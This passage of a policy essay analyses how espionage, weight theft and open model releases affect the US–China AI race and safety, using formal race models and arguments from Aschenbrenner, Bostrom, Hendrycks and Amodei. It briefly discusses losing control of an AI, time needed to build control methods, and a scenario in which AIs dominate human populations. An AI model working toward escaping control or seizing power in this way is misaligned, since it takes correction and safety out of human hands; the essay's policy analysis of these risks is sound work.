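Jordan's argument conflicts with Aschenbrenner's view that a lead of a year or more leaves time for safety and that leaks would take that time away. Aschenbrenner also doubts that China would be as cautious as the United States.

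Situational Awareness also explains why labs won't protect the lead on their own. Suppose strict security slows research by 10%. A lab that adopts it alone falls behind its competitors, but if every American lab adopts it, the country keeps a lead that it would otherwise lose to theft. If the country waits to improve security until it is close to superintelligence, it would have to either press on and let China steal the result, or stop to fix its security and risk losing the lead.

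Bostrom gives the example of a team that has a working AI but needs another six months to build and test ways to control it. In a close race, a team that does this work may lose the lead to a less careful one. Similarly, if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a team with a large lead can use it and stay ahead.

Bostrom expects openness to make the race closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them can get near the frontier. But he means the prompt release of all source code and research ideas, which goes much further than publishing weights. A release like Kimi K3's, with a detailed technical report and some of the training software, falls between the two. It should narrow the gap between developers, but by less than full openness would.

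A lead gives a country the opportunity to slow down, but its government may prefer to use the time to get further ahead. In the two-state model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the frontrunner can do either, while the laggard is tempted to cut corners to close the gap. A longer lead is therefore safest when the laggard has little chance of winning by taking risks.

### What the race models predict

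*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of how racing affects safety. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e*, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0.

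Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Lowering *s* by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by *µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case lowering *s* only adds risk. The two effects balance when *s* = *µ*/(*e* × *n*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*.

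More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Surprisingly, so does information about capabilities. The risk is always lowest when no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners on safety.

The race model leaves out theft, but theft is easy to add. Suppose the loser has a 50% chance of stealing the winner's working AI, and that stealing it would make the loser as well off as winning and would not harm the winner. Losing is then half as bad on average, so *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. A shared open AI model instead gives every team the same starting point, which might halve the range of capability *µ*, and it may bring in more teams. The table starts from two teams with *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1 and changes one thing at a time.

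| What the teams know | Risk of disaster at the start | If the loser may steal the AI | If the range of capability halves | If there are five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 63% | 70% |
| Their own capability | 50% | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% | 75% | 75% |

In all three cases, theft at the end of the race makes it safer, as Jordan's argument about such theft suggests, because losing becomes less painful. Openness makes the race more dangerous because a common starting point makes it closer. Theft in the middle of the race, which Aschenbrenner's argument concerns, would also make it closer, so the effect of theft depends on when it happens.

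*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a fictional theft from the AI 2027 scenario. During a race, a model's weights leak to a foreign power, and the leak sets off a sprint to copy the model and run it on a larger scale. The scenario shows that such a sprint is conceivable, but not how likely it is.

Some newer models of the race let knowledge pass from one side to the other. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower starts six months behind the leader and improves through its own research and through methods that flow from the leader. The flow equals a rate *δ* times the gap between them. This term doesn't separate stolen methods from published ones.

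In a simplified model, the leader makes *a* months of progress each month, the follower's own research makes *b*, and the flow of methods to the follower closes a fraction *δ* of the gap. The gap settles at (*a* − *b*)/*δ* months, where the flow of methods offsets the leader's faster research. For example, if *a* is 2 and *b* is 1.5, the gap settles at 0.5/*δ* months.

| Rate at which methods spread (*δ*) | Size of the settled lead | How long the leader could stop and stay ahead |
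|---|---|---|
| 5% of the gap per month | 10 months of progress | 5.8 months |
| 10% of the gap per month | 5 months of progress | 2.9 months |

Doubling the flow halves the time available for safety work. In both cases the leader would lose its lead before finishing Bostrom's six months of work on control, though in the first it would come close to finishing. Publishing methods does as much damage here as letting spies take them, if both raise *δ* by the same amount. Publishing weights alone would do less damage.

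Other theorists treat openness as a choice that competitors make during the race. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a winner-takes-all race in which players can publish all or part of their work, for example only the weights. Deciding whether such a race has a stable outcome of a certain simple kind is NP-hard in general, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for every case. A general rule that openness calms or intensifies races is therefore unlikely to hold.

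### Spying to copy and spying to watch

States spy on each other's AI projects to assess them as well as to copy them. Even a government with no use for a copy may want to know how far its rival has got and whether the rival is hiding a project.

When a rival releases a model openly, anyone can test it and learn that the rival's abilities are at least that good. But the release doesn't reveal whether the rival has something better.

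Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival has a dangerous secret project. The rival then publishes a strong open model, which it had a 50% chance of doing if it had such a project and a 60% chance if it didn't. Now suppose that a spy investigates instead. The spy would report a project 70% of the time if there was one and 5% of the time if there wasn't.

| What the government learns | Its estimate of the chance of a secret project |
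|---|---|
| Nothing new | 20% |
| The rival has published a strong open model | 17% |
| The spy has found nothing | 7% |
| The spy reports a secret project | 78% |

An open release barely changes other governments' estimates of whether a state has a secret project, because a state with one can also publish an older model. A government that was worried before the release will still want to spy, and may want to more if the open model is better than it expected. Kimi K3, for example, was better than many people in Silicon Valley expected.

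Information of this kind can make restraint possible. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses the problem for the case of two firms and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China.

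In the model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, and disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of it. The two firms can agree to develop AI only as fast as safety allows, which the paper calls pacing. Either can cheat by going faster. Its rival notices only after a lag and then races too, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built up. The longer the lag, the more tempting it is to cheat.

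To see how much the lag matters, suppose safety advances half as fast as the firms could, and the risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. Suppose also that a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's own profits by 65% and cuts its rival's by 26%, and that both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. The formula then gives the following limits.

| Yearly rate of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
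|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 22 months |
| 20% | 55 months |
| 25% or more | Any |

Anthropic and OpenAI have kept models private for months, and a military project could probably stay hidden for years. Spies who let a rival find out sooner can therefore help both sides hold back, even though neither side welcomes them. Open releases do this only if they include the newest models, and a state that means to cheat can leave those out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms commit to revealing internal progress, for example to an evaluator such as METR.

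*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same authors, is less optimistic about monitoring. In its model, each firm can stop for good, and its rival finds out after a delay. If detection is too slow, both firms may race until disaster strikes. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, they always do. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough.

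These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information raises the risk. Their teams choose a level of safety only once, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, so they can reward restraint. A race between states lasts for years and involves many decisions, so the newer models are more realistic on this point. But the older result is still a useful warning, since a government that learns its rival is a month behind may well take more risks. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *AI race* adds that a widespread belief that ignorance is safe might encourage secrecy and make trust harder to build.

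### Deterrence that depends on spies

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that espionage helps keep the peace between states. They argue that no great power will let a rival gain complete dominance through AI, or risk losing control of an AI, if it can sabotage the rival's project first. States that expect sabotage then have little reason to bid for dominance. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

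A state has to find a dangerous project before it can sabotage it, so the standoff depends on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues think spying is easy at most companies, where one unknown flaw in the iPhone or the messaging service Slack would be enough. Their ladder of escalation puts reading a developer's messages on the lowest rung, stealing weights and secretly degrading a training run on the next, and attacks on data centres above that. A lab that discovers an intruder may find it hard to tell which of these the intruder came to do.

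They therefore want labs to protect their models from well-funded terrorists and from employees who would leak them on principle, but they consider it implausible to keep out the most capable states. A serious attempt could take years and drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. It would also raise the risk of escalation, since a rival that can't see into a project may assume the worst.

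They don't conclude that labs should publish their models instead. They worry about theft by a rival superpower, but they think publicly releasing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse. A superpower has a lot to lose and can be deterred, while terrorists with a free copy may not be. Their plan for calming the rivalry therefore combines more monitoring with an international agreement against publishing models that have the skills of an expert virologist.

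The plan's weak point is that spies may misjudge what they see. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much the company's progress had sped up. A spy reading stolen messages would usually know less, and might have to advise a government on whether to attack a data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by recommending inspections, so that states don't have to rely on espionage alone. They also suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's code on site and report only whether the project follows the rules, so that a state could monitor the project without copying its code. They admit that this idea is still speculative, and both sides would have to trust the system.

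### A model trained in secret

Amodei replied to the industry's open letter in a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that his primary fear was an authoritarian government gaining more powerful AI than the United States, which that government could use for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. He argued that this fear does not depend on whether the government's companies publish their weights, because "the most dangerous model may be one that is trained in secret" and given only to China's army and security ministry.

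If he is right, even many excellent open models would do little to reassure rivals. A government would most want its spies to find the secret model. But Amodei slightly understates how much open weights matter. A secret project can start from published weights and methods, as the outside team did openly when it further trained DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips. This could save a lot of time for a country that is far behind.

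Amodei wants to restrict China's access to powerful chips and chipmaking equipment so that it can't train a secret model. He also wants to stop large-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. If chips are the real limit, they are also worth monitoring. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily detect undeclared data centres, although satellite images don't show what model is being trained inside.

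Supporters of openness would respond to the secret model differently, by making sure that nobody is helpless against it. Elon Musk gave this reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, saying that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower". Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, considers the fear of concentrated power justified, and Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay also relies on a balance of power. Wide access would certainly help countries without a frontier lab. If a secret model were only slightly better than the best free one, they could use the free one to defend their networks and would be much harder to dominate.

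The argument is weaker if the secret model is far ahead, or if attack is easier than defence. Amodei expects attack to be easier in biology, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against a pandemic takes years. He therefore wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks, since it would suffer from them too.

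Bostrom gives another reason to doubt the balance. AIs built from the same published design may all have the same flaw, so they won't necessarily check one another. Even a stable balance between AIs might not protect people. In Bostrom's comparison to seventeenth-century Europe, the AIs are the strong states, and human populations are small principalities hoping they have joined the winning side.

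Finally, equal access to a model doesn't give states equal power. Bostrom notes that when everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Suppose two states download the same open model, but one has enough chips to run a million copies and the other can run only a hundred thousand. The second state has no better model to steal, but it still has a strong reason to find out what the first is doing with its million copies.
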